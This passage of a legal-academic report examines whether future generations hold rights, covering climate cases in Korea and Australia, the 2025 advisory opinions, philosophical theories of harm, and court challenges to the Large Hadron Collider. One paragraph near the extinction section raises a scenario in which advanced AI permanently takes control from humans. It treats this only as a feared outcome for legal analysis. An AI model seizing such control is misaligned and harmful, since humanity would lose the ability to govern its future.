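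The court found a breach of the constitutional right to a healthy and pleasant environment. The state must take at least minimum measures that are appropriate and effective, and a climate law that set no emissions targets for nineteen years did not qualify. The complainants had also argued, much as the successful complainants in Germany had, that the law would unfairly restrict their later freedom. The judges considered this argument as part of the environmental right, and therefore found a breach of the state's duty to protect people. The German judges had declined to find such a breach over a very similar gap in their law.

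The Korean judges said more about posterity than the German judges did. They quoted the promise in the constitution's preamble to secure liberty and happiness "for ourselves and our posterity forever". They concluded that limiting the burden on the future was necessary to protect the liberty of future citizens and to give present and future generations equal protection of their rights. Taken literally, this means people not yet born have rights that deserve equal protection. However, the first group of complainants, all born between 2001 and 2006, had called themselves members of future generations, and the judges did not specify whom they meant by the term. Down To Earth reported that the targets failed to safeguard the rights of future generations, but the judges found only that the law violated the rights of citizens who had complained.

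The court left the provision in force temporarily and gave the legislature until 28 February 2026 to amend it, but the legislature missed the deadline. In June, Kim (2026) reported in *김성환 기후장관 "탄소중립법 개정, 가장 강력한 감축 목표치 제안돼야"*, for the daily Segye Ilbo, that the climate minister blamed disagreements between the parties and among ministries.

The National Assembly passed the amendment on 26 August 2026, two years after the ruling. The new targets, as the news magazine Hankyoreh 21 set them out in *탄소감축 경로 법에 명시됐지만… 부담은 미래세대에* (2026), are ranges:

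| Year | Required cut from the 2018 level | Cut on a straight line to zero in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 53–61% | 53% |
| 2040 | 69–80% | 69% |
| 2045 | 84–90% | 84% |

The bottom of each range is therefore the straight line, and the top reflects faster early cuts. According to Hankyoreh 21, the main regulations, including the emissions trading system, follow the bottom figure. It also reported that in a public consultation organised by parliament, 77.9% of the citizens' panel and 75% of a panel representing future generations preferred early cuts. Campaigners called the upper figures a deception.

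The critics' political objection is fair, since the legislature did not choose the option favored by the panel meant to speak for the future. But the amendment probably meets the court's main demand. The judges had asked for quantitative targets up to 2050 and left their level and spacing to the legislature, and they had accepted a 2030 target only a little above the straight line. A court that enforces a duty to plan may therefore get a plan that still leaves much of the work for later.

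### Sharma

In Australia, eight teenagers tried to reach a similar result through the law of negligence, which requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others. In 2020 they sued the federal environment minister to block approval of a coal mine extension in New South Wales. An 86-year-old nun, Brigid Arthur, acted as their legal guardian in the case, which became known as *Sharma* after one of the teenagers, Anjali Sharma.

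The teenagers sued on behalf of all Australian residents who were under eighteen when the case began, but not people yet to be born. This was sensible because a negligence claim requires an injured person, and a ten-year-old in 2020 may well be alive in 2090.

On 27 May 2021 Justice Mordecai Bromberg of the Federal Court held that the minister owed these children a duty to take reasonable care not to cause them death or injury through the mine's carbon dioxide. The extension would lead to about 100 million tonnes of emissions and warm the planet by perhaps one eighteen-thousandth of a degree. Bromberg thought even this could matter, because a small addition might help push the climate past a tipping point. He accepted evidence that about a million of the children could expect to go to hospital with heat stress during their lives. But he refused an injunction because nobody had shown that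 the minister was about to breach the duty. She approved the mine that September.

On 15 March 2022 three appeal judges unanimously overturned the ruling, each for partly different reasons. Chief Justice James Allsop thought the duty would make courts judge questions of high policy that they were not fit to judge. Justice Jonathan Beach found the link between the minister and the children too weak and the possible liability too open-ended, but he did not think policy ruled out a duty. Justice Michael Wheelahan thought the statute under which the minister acted, which concerned threatened species and water, gave no basis for a duty to protect children from climate change. All three accepted that climate change was dangerous. The children did not appeal to the High Court.

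*Sharma* shows how much the winning cases depended on their legal basis. The Dutch, Swiss and Korean plaintiffs could rely on a right to protection that was already in a treaty or constitution. Australia has no national bill of rights, so the teenagers had to persuade judges to extend a duty of care that usually applies to drivers and doctors. Even when they won at first, the court issued a declaration but no order.

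### The 2025 advisory opinions

In July 2025 two international courts published advisory opinions on climate change. An advisory opinion answers a legal question without a plaintiff or defendant, so the judges can discuss future generations without first deciding who may speak for them.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, published its opinion on 3 July in reply to questions from Chile and Colombia. It recognised a right to a healthy climate as part of the right to a healthy environment. The right protects each person individually, and also the collective interest of present and future generations, and of other species, in a climate fit to live in. A narrow majority also held that nature has rights of its own, and that international law absolutely forbids conduct that irreversibly damages the ecosystems on which life depends,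 a rule that states cannot set aside by agreement.

No other international court has gone as far towards including unborn people in a right. But the opinion includes them as members of a collective, alongside the living and the natural world, and does not say that any particular unborn person has a claim. If a living person invoked the collective side of the right in an actual case, the judges could explain how it fits with individual claims.

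The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave its opinion on 23 July. The UN General Assembly had asked for it in 2023 after a campaign by Vanuatu's government and law students from the Pacific islands. The Assembly asked, among other things, what legal consequences states face with respect to "peoples and individuals of the present and future generations" if they have harmed the climate.

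The judges unanimously held that states have binding duties to protect the climate, under treaties and under customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. A state must use due diligence to prevent significant harm, including by regulating private companies. If it fails, it may have to stop the wrongful conduct and make reparation. Licensing or subsidising fossil fuel production could be a breach.

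The court was more reserved about future generations. The question put to it expressly mentioned them, but the judges did not say that future generations have rights. The court wrote that states need to take the interests of later generations into account. It treated intergenerational equity as a guide to interpreting other rules, not as a separate source of duties. Whether individuals could make claims against a state would depend on the treaty or rule they relied on.

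Neither opinion orders a state to do anything. But the rules the judges interpreted are already binding, so a state that rejects an opinion has to argue that the judges misread the law. The Inter-American Court also expects national judges in its member states to consider its opinions when they apply the American Convention. The opinions will probably have the most effect in national courts, where a plaintiff who already has standing can cite them to show what a vague duty requires.

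### The Maastricht Principles and the UN Declaration

The strongest statement that unborn people have rights is in the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which a group of human rights experts adopted in February 2023 and which are not legally binding. The Principles define future generations as those that do not yet exist but will exist and inherit the Earth, which excludes living children. According to the Principles, human rights have no limit in time, and states must already respect the rights of people who come later, give them some form of representation in decisions, and provide remedies. The experts added that the Principles do not oblige anyone to have children or justify interfering with abortion.

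The Principles also list as a violation permitting scientific research that poses a reasonably foreseeable and substantial risk to the human rights of future generations. They give genetic engineering and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) as examples. A lawyer could quote this wording, which could easily extend to other dangerous research. But the experts presented it as their reading of existing law, and no state has agreed to it.

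States did agree to the Declaration on Future Generations, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. It uses nearly the same definition, but it mostly refers to the needs and interests of future generations, where the experts had referred to their rights. Governments promised to harness the benefits of new technologies and reduce the risks through effective and inclusive governance. They set no limit on any technology and created no complaints procedure.

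The two texts suggest that governments prefer to promise unborn people consideration rather than recognise that they have human rights. The experts who wrote that unborn people have human rights did not need anyone's consent, whereas states would have to honour those rights.

### How often the unborn had rights

None of the five lawsuits rested on the rights of people not yet born:

| Case | Who sued | Did the unborn count? | Duty found | Order |
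|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Urgenda* (2019) | A foundation and 886 individuals | Not needed for the final ruling | Protect residents from dangerous warming | Cut emissions by at least 25% by 2020 |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024) | An association and four women | As a reason for review and early targets | Protect living people through an adequate climate framework | Fix the framework, by means of the state's choice |
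| *Duarte Agostinho* (2024) | Six young people | Not reached | None | None |
| South Korea (2024) | 255 people, one of them unborn at filing | As a reason to limit later burdens | Protect citizens' right to a healthy environment | Amend the law by February 2026 |
| *Sharma* (2021, overturned 2022) | Eight teenagers for all Australian children | No | A duty of care, rejected on appeal | None |

The three successful cases rested on a state's duty to protect people alive when the court ruled. In two, an organisation won on behalf of living residents, and in the third the complainants won on their own constitutional right. The German ruling of 2021 fits the same pattern.

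Concern for future generations still had some influence on the Swiss and Korean cases. It helped the judges reject the argument that a government with a decent target for 2030 could leave the 2040s for later, and require targets for the whole path to net zero emissions. Korea amended its law partly as a result.

However, the judges did not have to choose between living people and future generations in any of these cases, or protect future generations from a danger that would not harm anyone alive today.

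## Can people who do not yet exist hold rights?

Judges have seldom had to answer this question, because the cases had living plaintiffs whose claims they could decide instead. Lawyers and philosophers have argued about it since the 1970s. They mostly agree that people born in 2100 will have rights in 2100, and that people alive now should not ruin the planet for them. They disagree about whether those people have rights now. The answer affects who can sue, because a representative could claim an existing right in court today. It also affects what a lawyer can argue about human extinction, after which nobody would be born to hold a right.

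### Trusts and inheritances

Private law already protects some people before they exist. A woman can leave a house in trust for all her grandchildren, including any not yet conceived, and the trustee must look after it for them from the start. If the trustee tries to sell the house and keep the money, a court can step in before the grandchildren are born and appoint someone to represent them. Under German inheritance law, a child conceived before a relative's death and born alive afterwards inherits as if it had already been born.

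Supporters of rights for future generations argue that the law could protect a forest or the climate for people not yet born, just as a woman can put her house in trust for future grandchildren. But the woman chooses the beneficiaries and the trustee and specifies in a document what the grandchildren will get, and nobody has drawn up such a document for the planet. English and American law also traditionally limited private trusts of this kind to roughly a lifetime plus twenty-one years, and a claim for people born in 2300 would run far past that limit.

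The dispute also depends on what a right is. According to the will theory, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty, as when a lender decides whether to enforce or forgive a debt. An unborn person cannot exercise that control, but neither can a baby, and many philosophers reject the theory for that reason. According to the interest theory, a person has a right if their interest is important enough to put others under a duty. People born in 2100 will have an interest in breathable air, so they could have rights under this theory, though its supporters disagree about whether an interest that nobody has yet can create a right now.

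In the 1980s, the American law professor Edith Brown Weiss extended the idea of a trust to the whole Earth. *Defending the Future* (Slobodian, 2020) explains that in this "planetary trust", each generation inherits the planet and must pass it on in no worse condition. To work out what that requires, one can imagine all generations agreeing on how to share the planet's resources before any of them learns when it will live. Brown Weiss concluded that each generation must conserve the variety of natural resources, so that later people have choices, as well as the quality of the environment and fair access to it. The rights that correspond to these duties belong to generations as groups, and individuals share in them once they are born.

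### The non-identity problem

Giving the rights to groups is partly a way around the non-identity problem, an objection the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each person grew from one particular egg and sperm, and would not exist if their parents had conceived a month later. A large public policy changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few generations it changes who is born. Suppose a government keeps burning coal and a woman born in 2150 suffers from the heat. If the government had closed its coal plants in 2030, her parents would probably never have met, and other people would have been born instead. She cannot say the coal made her worse off, because without it she would not be alive. If her life is worth living, it seems nobody has harmed her.

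Parfit thought such a policy could be wrong even if it made no particular person worse off. Other philosophers measure harm against a fixed minimum, so anyone who lacks clean water suffers a violation, whatever the alternative would have been for them. Human rights courts often reason this way. For example, a prisoner in a filthy cell does not have to prove that he would have been healthier at home. Judges have found the puzzle harder in "wrongful life" suits, where they could not avoid it. In these suits, a disabled child claims that a doctor's negligence led to the child's birth. Most American courts have rejected these claims, largely because they could not compare life with never having existed.

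If a generation holds the right, it does not matter which individuals belong to it. Slobodian finds this idea attractive but incomplete. She doubts that an abstract group of possible people can legally hold rights, and by the time its members are born they cannot object to decisions that led to their own conception. Generations also overlap so much that any line between them is arbitrary. Treating all later people as one community avoids drawing lines, but people born in ten years and people born in a thousand may need different things. Slobodian suggests that identifying a rights-holder may be unnecessary, because an obligation can exist without a specific right.

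### Who are the future generations?

Lawyers who argue for future generations often do not say whom they mean by the term. Nolan, in *Children and Future Generations Rights before the Courts* (2024), compared how litigants and judges in several countries used it. Colombia's Supreme Court wrote of "future generations, including children who brought this action". In a Brazilian case, young plaintiffs said they were protecting their own future and that of their great-grandchildren. Twelve Austrian children relied on a constitutional law that protects each child's interests "with regards to intergenerational equity", but claimed only on behalf of children alive today. German judges treated the complainants and the unborn as separate groups.

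Nolan accepts that children can be good stand-ins for the unborn when the two groups' interests align, but those interests can conflict. A child alive now might gain from a power plant that supplies cheap electricity and leaves waste for people in the year 2500. A judge who treats the child and those later people as "future generations" will miss the conflict. Nolan argues that judges cannot balance rights without knowing what those rights cover and who holds them.

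Pinto e Netto (2026), a constitutional lawyer at Leiden University, makes the fullest recent case against present rights for the unborn in *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"*. She begins with the same problem, that future generations are a vaguely defined group. The group changes constantly as babies are born, and people born in ten years may have interests that conflict with those of people born in a hundred. She also asks how much unborn children in Sweden and Guinea have in common for legal purposes.

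Pinto e Netto's main argument is that constitutional rights often collide, and a judge has to decide how much weight each deserves in the circumstances. Nobody knows how people in 2150 will live or what they will want, so a judge cannot tell which rights will collide, let alone weigh them. She fears that if judges tried, they might rank the supposed needs of the unborn above the social rights of poor people now.

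She also thinks scholars have credited courts with recognising rights when they did not. One of her examples is Sulyok's statement that the Dutch Supreme Court, in *Urgenda*, found a failure to protect the rights of future Dutch citizens, although the judges relied on the rights of people already alive. In January 2026, a district court in The Hague decided a climate case brought by Greenpeace and eight residents of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. According to Pinto e Netto, the court relied on equality and on the state's duties to the island's present population, and declined to recognise future generations as rights-holders in their own right.

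The argument about weighing is convincing for people centuries away, but weaker for basic needs, since a judge can predict that people in 2150 will need water and food. It would also count against enforcing a *duty* to posterity, which Pinto e Netto does not intend, because a court enforcing that duty must also form some view of what posterity will need.

### Humphreys and the replies

Other critics object to the phrase "future generations" itself. Humphreys, in *Against future generations* (2022), argued that lawyers should stop presenting climate change as a matter of responsibility to later generations. He examined the talk of sacrifice and legacy that usually accompanies the phrase, how experts construct scenarios of the future, and how future costs are discounted, and concluded that appeals to future generations obscure the issue and blur important boundaries. Pinto e Netto takes from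 Humphreys the point that concern for fairness between generations must go with concern for fairness within the present one. For instance, a limit on flying means little to the many people who have never flown.

The *European Journal of International Law*, which published the article, carried two replies in 2023. Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, Ayan Garg and Shubhangi Agarwalla argued in *In Defence of Future Generations* that the idea has "emancipatory power" and could help rebuild international law around solidarity across time and space. They wanted scholars and lawyers to work with the communities most exposed to climate change to keep the idea tied to real experience. The title of Peter Lawrence's reply states its position: *International Law Must Respond to the Reality of Future Generations*. Humphreys (2023) answered both in *Taking future generations seriously*.

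Much of this exchange is about whether talk of posterity distracts people from present injustice or moves them to act, which is hard to settle by legal argument. It is easier to check the defenders' claim that, since *Oposa*, judges have tended to read the rights of future generations into their constitutions. The Colombian judgment supports this claim, but the Dutch, German and Swiss cases do not.

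Jones (2025) makes a different complaint in *No Future for Future Generations*, that the future generations considered in international environmental law include only some people and leave out the rest of nature.

### Duties without rights

Several writers look for a way to protect future people without deciding whether they hold rights. Pinto e Netto uses the idea of an objective duty, which she takes from the German legal theorist Robert Alexy. She adds that constitutions are written to last. Someone born in 2080 will have rights at birth, as long as the legal order and a habitable country still exist. The state's duty now is to preserve both, so the person needs no rights in advance.

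This is close to how the German court used Article 20a, and it avoids the non-identity problem because the state owes the same duty no matter who is born. One objection comes from the German constitutional scholar Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, who argued that if basic rights also bind the state as general principles, judges gain power over every area of law at parliament's expense. An individual right at least limits judges to one person's complaint.

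Carey (2022) argues in *Circumventing the Non-identity Problem* that if people now alive honoured their moral duties to one another, the results would be much the same as if they had duties to the unborn. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Future Rights of Present Generations* also focuses on living people, but for a historical reason. Writers took up the rights of future generations in the 1970s, when environmental damage seemed far off and politics favoured the present. Warming now threatens people already born, who can claim their own future rights, as the German complainants did.

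Sulyok focuses on how governments act rather than on who holds rights. She understands the rule of law as a protection against arbitrary power. In her view, a present government acts arbitrarily if it takes the benefit of a policy and leaves the damage to people who had no say in it, fully aware of the harm after solid scientific warnings. Courts already check official decisions for arbitrariness, and Sulyok argues that they can extend this and other familiar checks, such as the bans on discrimination and on vague laws, to cover harm to future generations. Because the wrong lies in how the government decided, a judge can identify it without settling who holds which rights.

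Sulyok's approach is the most useful of these to a court, because judges already do what it requires. But a plaintiff still needs standing to ask for the review, and the charge depends on what the government knew, so it is strongest where scientists agree. Sulyok names nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence among the threats to future generations, but confines her study to environmental and climate policy.

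### What constitutions say

Araujo and Koessler (2021), in *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, reviewed every national written constitution, past and present, to find when they began to mention future generations and in what words. By 2021, 81 of 196 constitutions (41%) mentioned them. The total covers the 193 UN members plus Kosovo, Palestine and Taiwan.

Until 1989, most constitutional references to future generations were in preambles, near words such as liberty and welfare. From 1990, drafters increasingly put them in articles with legal force and connected them with the environment, natural resources or public debt. Africa, Eastern Europe and Central Asia have an especially large share of these references, and many of the constitutions containing them date from the end of colonial or communist rule. JESC (2025), a Jesuit social centre that campaigns on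 the subject, counted such provisions in 15 of the 27 EU states.

In these figures, a line in a preamble counts the same as a binding article. Araujo and Koessler reported on Verfassungsblog (2022), a site about constitutional law, that most of the provisions impose duties on the state, though some mention rights. They found no case in which a court had enforced an explicit right of future generations. Norway's constitution says that the right to a healthy environment is to be safeguarded for future generations too, but the country's Supreme Court has said that the threshold for enforcing this is "very high". In Brazil a Supreme Court judge referred repeatedly to the rights of future generations when she ordered a plan against deforestation within 60 days, but a colleague paused the ruling.

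### What legal academics think

For *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022), Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter asked 516 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world to rate, from 0 to 100, how well the law protects various groups and how well it should. The academics wanted much more protection for people living in the far future than they thought the law now gives, and roughly as much as they thought living people already have. More than 1,000 American adults gave similar answers in a separate survey.

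Martínez and Winter also asked whether existing law offers a reasonable basis for letting each group sue. The Environmental Law Institute, an American research body, gives these results:

| Group | Academics who saw a reasonable legal basis for standing |
|---|---|
| People within the country | 99% |
| People in other countries | 90% |
| The environment | 74% |
| People living up to 100 years from now | 68% |
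| Non-human animals | 59% |
| People living more than 100 years from now | 51% |

Martínez and Winter asked the academics whether there was a reasonable basis in at least some cases, so the percentages do not predict how a judge would rule. Harris, who summarised the study, notes that 80.4% of the academics were at least somewhat liberal, although conservatives gave similar answers. People who care about the subject may also have been more willing to take part. Both this survey and the constitution count appeared as working papers of the Legal Priorities Project, a research group interested in using law to protect the distant future.

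The two summaries even disagree about whether future generations have ever had standing. Harris writes that no court has allowed them to sue, while the Environmental Law Institute says a handful have and lists *Oposa* among them. The summaries presumably differ on whether to count children who sue on behalf of the unborn, which is the confusion Nolan described.

The academics were less confident about AI than about any other danger on the list. When asked whether the law has predictable and feasible ways to influence the world more than a century from now, 84% said yes for climate change, 66% for nuclear war and 56% for artificial intelligence.

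### If nobody is left

Climate change harms people who will exist. Even in a very hot world somebody will be alive in 2150 to suffer from the heat, and the judges who divided the burden of emissions cuts could assume that there would be someone on the other side of the division. Extinction removes that assumption. If an accident killed everyone in 2060, it would wrong the people it killed, including children born after today. The harder question is whether it would also wrong the people who would otherwise have been born later. The theories give different answers:

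| Theory | Ruined climate in 2150 | Extinction in 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm means making a particular person worse off | Wrongs only people who would have been born anyway | Wrongs only the people killed |
| Everyone who exists has a right to a minimum standard | Wrongs everyone living below it | Wrongs only the people killed |
| Generations hold rights as groups | Wrongs the generation of 2150 | Unclear, since no later generation exists |
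| The state has a duty that nobody holds as a right | A breach | A breach, if the duty includes human survival |
| Knowing harm to posterity is arbitrary government | A breach if the government knew | A breach if the government knew |

The second row is based on a point by the philosopher Axel Gosseries, whom Pinto e Netto quotes. He argues that future people's rights should count today, but only if those people will exist. Rights that depend on existing cannot include a right to exist. An unpleasant consequence is that a government that leaves behind a poisoned planet violates the rights of billions of later people, whereas one that causes a quick extinction violates only the rights of its contemporaries.

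Brown Weiss's trust theory only partly solves the problem of extinction. A trustee who burns down a house held for future grandchildren breaks the trust even if no grandchild is ever born. But in private law someone else would then inherit and could complain, whereas no one would inherit the Earth after human extinction. The theory does better if the beneficiary is humanity as a single community that includes past and present people, an idea Slobodian gives as one of its foundations. Extinction would then destroy a group that already exists. The law against genocide is a partial precedent, since it protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups as such, not only the lives of their members.

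A duty without a right-holder is the simplest basis for a legal claim, because the state breaks it as soon as it takes the risk. Judge Staton's perpetuity principle in *Juliana* is such a duty. The Maastricht Principles confirm that nobody is obliged to have children, so a critic could argue that the unborn lose nothing they were owed if none are born. But that leaves the choice to living people, and a catastrophe would take it from all of them.

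Many people have given up a great deal, beyond what duty required, so that others could achieve something later. In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard defend the view that we wrong those people if we fail to carry on the work they made possible. They were replying to Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who questioned whether such sacrifices create a duty to prevent extinction. This view identifies victims who did exist, but it would be hard to use in court because the dead, like people not yet born, generally cannot bring claims.

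Parfit's reason for thinking extinction terrible did not depend on it wronging anyone. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but he saw a much bigger one between the two wars, because the surviving 1% could have rebuilt civilisation and had descendants for a very long time. A legislature can act on that reasoning, but a court usually needs a legal duty or an injured person, and the size of the lost future does not establish either.

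The distinction matters for AI risk because extinction is not the only outcome people fear. If advanced AI permanently took control from humans but left them alive, people would still be born, but into a world they could not govern. They would exist, and their freedom could fall below a minimum standard, as the health of people in a ruined climate could. Theories that give rights to future people therefore apply more easily to permanent loss of control than to extinction, even though most people would consider extinction worse.

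## What have courts done with earlier claims that a technology could destroy the world?

Several people have asked courts to stop a machine they believed could end all life on Earth, and no court has done so. The best-known suits concerned the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. The plaintiffs feared a single event that most physicists thought impossible, whereas climate plaintiffs could point to warming that had already begun and that governments accepted as fact. The collider courts therefore had to consider how much evidence a plaintiff needs when the danger is disputed but the loss would be total.

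### The American suit against the collider

CERN, the European organisation for nuclear research, built the Large Hadron Collider to smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine had reached. In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, who had no lawyer, asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt it. They argued that the collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet. They also feared a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that would turn the Earth into the same kind of matter, and a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle that might set off another runaway reaction.

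Wagner and Sancho had to name a law that someone had broken. No accelerator safety rule existed, so they relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions". They invoked it because American agencies had helped to pay for the collider. They also cited a European document on the precautionary principle, but the judge rejected that argument because the United States had never adopted the document as law.

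On 26 September 2008, Judge Helen Gillmor of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*, a case about the Large Hadron Collider, without ruling on the physics or on standing. US agencies had contributed $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and the United States could attend CERN's council meetings but not vote. She found that this was too little money and control to make the collider a major federal action. She acknowledged that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in politics.

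The government had also argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing. According to Tan, who wrote about the case for a University of Michigan law journal, it said that Sancho had no injury personal to him because he would be affected only if the whole world were destroyed. On appeal, the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) made a similar argument for a group of physicists, including two Nobel laureates, who thought Wagner had misread their earlier brief as supporting him.

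On 24 August 2010, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* because Wagner had no standing. The three judges required a "credible threat of harm" and found that Wagner had shown, at most, that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences". They did not adopt the government's argument that a danger to everyone does not injure anyone in particular.

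Wagner also failed on causation and redressability, so stronger scientific evidence of danger would not have saved the case. CERN controlled the collider, and the plaintiffs had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so an order against the US agencies would not have affected the collider's operation. Like the 2026 decision in *Lighthiser*, the ruling is unpublished.

Suits in Europe ended sooner. A Swiss court dismissed one in 2008 because a treaty gives CERN immunity in Switzerland. That August, the European Court of Human Rights refused an urgent request in a short e-mail that gave no reasons.

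### Kalkar and residual risk

German judges had a standard for such claims from a dispute over nuclear power. In 1972 the authorities licensed a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses. A farm owner challenged the licence. According to Quimbee's *Kalkar Case I*, the Atomic Energy Act required a licence holder to take every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology".

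On 8 August 1978 the Constitutional Court upheld the Act. The judges held that the state may license such a plant only if, by the current standard of science and technology, serious damage is practically excluded. They did not require absolute certainty, because no technology could provide it. They held that doubts beyond what they called the threshold of practical reason are a residual risk that all citizens must bear in a technological society.

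In the English translation published by the University of Texas School of Law, the judges added that parliament may have to re-examine its policy if unforeseen developments call it into question. They saw no need for that yet, since Kalkar was only a prototype. The ruling left the reactor legal. *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history of the project, records that the builders finished the reactor in 1985 but could not get permission to start it because the party governing the state had turned against nuclear energy. The project ended in March 1991.

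### The German collider order

A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 km from CERN, asked the German courts to make Germany, a CERN member, press for a limit on the collider's energy. She wanted it held to the level of older accelerators until experiments had disproved the danger. She said that in the worst case the planet had less than five years left. The administrative courts refused, and on 18 February 2010 a panel of the Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), declined to take her case.

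The panel set out a standard that sounds favourable to her. The greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability needed to oblige the state to act, and harm of "apocalyptic" proportions must be practically excluded. Where experts discuss a comprehensible possibility of such harm, or cannot completely exclude it, the state must take precautions, and if it is helping to create the danger, it must stop doing so.

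She lost because the judges required her to show first that a danger existed. A warning must meet minimum standards before the state has to investigate or refute it:

- it must deal with the evidence against it, at a professional level of argument;
- it cannot rest on general distrust of physics or contradict the field's established knowledge;
- the chain of causes it describes must be open to independent testing;
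- it must show at least a conceivable link between the experiment and the harm, however large the harm.

The complainant had repeated warnings that may have come from specialists and added ideas of her own, such as an "atto-quasar", that nobody had published or worked out even in outline. Physicists had replied to the black hole theory that they expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, that cosmic rays had produced similar collisions in the atmosphere throughout the Earth's history, and that certain dense stars could not exist if tiny black holes destroyed them. The dissenting scientists said only that nobody had refuted their models.

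The judges distinguished Kalkar on this point. Everybody agreed that a reactor holds deadly radioactive material, and the dispute was whether engineers could keep it from escaping. With the collider, the dispute was whether the danger existed. The judges feared that if an unrefuted possibility were enough to stop an experiment, an objector could stop any experiment by inventing a catastrophe.

The headline *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) therefore overstates what the court required of her, which was a coherent account of how the disaster could happen rather than proof that it would.

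The judges also refused to settle the scientific dispute. They said that weighing rival opinions is the government's job, and that courts check only whether it has considered all defensible findings and made a responsible assessment. This division of labour makes sense in most cases, but Germany helped to fund and govern CERN, so the judges were deferring to a government with a share in the project it was assessing. They did not decide whether the state has any duty to protect people from an international organisation to which it belongs.

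### Johnson's analysis

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Eric Johnson, then a law professor at the University of North Dakota, asked what would happen if a judge had to decide such a case on its merits. He argued that American rules on preliminary injunctions, expert evidence and cost-benefit analysis all fail when the alleged harm is the destruction of the world. He did not include standing among these rules, although Wagner lost on that ground a year later.

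A preliminary injunction stops an activity until trial. Under one common test, a plaintiff must raise "serious questions" and show that refusing the order would cause much more hardship than granting it. The loss of the Earth would outweigh any delay to a physics experiment, so the ruling would depend on whether the questions are serious. A judge might have to decide that within ten days without being able to follow the physics.

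Expert evidence helps judges less than usual in these cases. Federal judges ask whether a theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether the field accepts it. But testing the black hole theory means running the collider, which would destroy the world if the critics were right. General acceptance also helps little when critics claim that the field has misjudged its own experiment.

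Cost-benefit analysis usually asks whether a precaution costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. If the loss is infinite, a probability of zero gives no expected loss, and one in a trillion gives an infinite one. Putting a price on extinction avoids infinity but gives wildly different answers. Judge Richard Posner had tried this for an earlier accelerator on Long Island, and Johnson tried other methods. The last column below applies a one-in-a-million risk, Posner's figure for ten years of operation, before any discounting:

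| How extinction is valued | Total loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Posner: $50,000 for each of 6 billion people, doubled for future lives | $600 trillion | $600 million |
| Johnson: $5 million for each living person | $30 quadrillion | $30 billion |
| Johnson: $129,000 per year of life, for 6 billion people over 5 billion years | $3.87 septillion | $3.87 quintillion |
| American common law, which awards nothing for death itself | Possibly zero | Possibly zero |

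Posner discounted his estimated loss to $500 trillion and found that the accelerator would cost society $100 million more than it was worth. Johnson changed two of Posner's guesses slightly and got a gain of $1.1 billion. Johnson seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future lives. Restoring it cuts the gain to about $950 million, which still supports the point that the method is too fragile to decide a case. The table also shows how much the result depends on how future people are counted. Posner gave all of them together the same weight as the living, and counting each one would make the loss far larger than every other number in the calculation.

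Johnson proposed that judges instead examine the people who assess the risk. They would ask how new the underlying theory is, how likely mistakes are, whether the researchers could voice doubts, and whether they had a stake in the answer. A safety report on the Long Island accelerator had said that a risk of up to one in 5,000, under its most cautious assumptions, left "a comfortable margin of error". After the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent objected, the authors recalculated the upper limit as one in 50,000 and stopped saying what risk was acceptable.

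The collider's defenders had also changed their arguments. In 1999 physicists said accelerators were too weak to make black holes. When new theories suggested otherwise, they argued that the black holes would evaporate, and when a leading theorist questioned that, they relied on observations of eight stars. A German brochure on the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's website says that independent scientists endorsed CERN's final safety report. Johnson's complaint, however, was that everyone who wrote that report or the main paper behind it had links to CERN.

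Johnson borrowed a formula from Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, to show why mistakes matter so much:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the safety argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose experts put the risk at one in a billion, and their argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. If the risk would be one in 1,000 in that case, the total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the experts' figure. But nobody knows the risk if the argument is flawed, so a judge could choose almost any result.

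Some of Johnson's tests are also too broad. Ambition, loyalty and career interests exist in every large research project, so their presence alone does not show that a project is dangerous. However, courts are good at uncovering them, because they can order people to hand over documents and testify under oath. Johnson did not expect a disaster and took no position on whether a judge should stop the collider. The collider has since run at high energies for years without harm.

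Johnson relied on *Harris Stanley Coal* to argue that courts have the power to act on a small risk. In that 1946 case, a railway sued to stop a mine from removing the coal pillars that held up a mountainside. The appeals court granted protection although a fatal landslide was unlikely, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". The case is the best American precedent for an injunction against an improbable catastrophe. But everyone understood how a landslide could hit a train, so the case is closer to Kalkar than to the collider.

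### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

Nobody disputed the danger of nuclear weapons when the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits their threat or use. In its advisory opinion of 8 July 1996, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the court wrote that these weapons could destroy all civilisation and the planet's entire ecosystem, and that radiation could cause illness and genetic defects in future generations. It described the environment as the living space and health of human beings, "including generations unborn".

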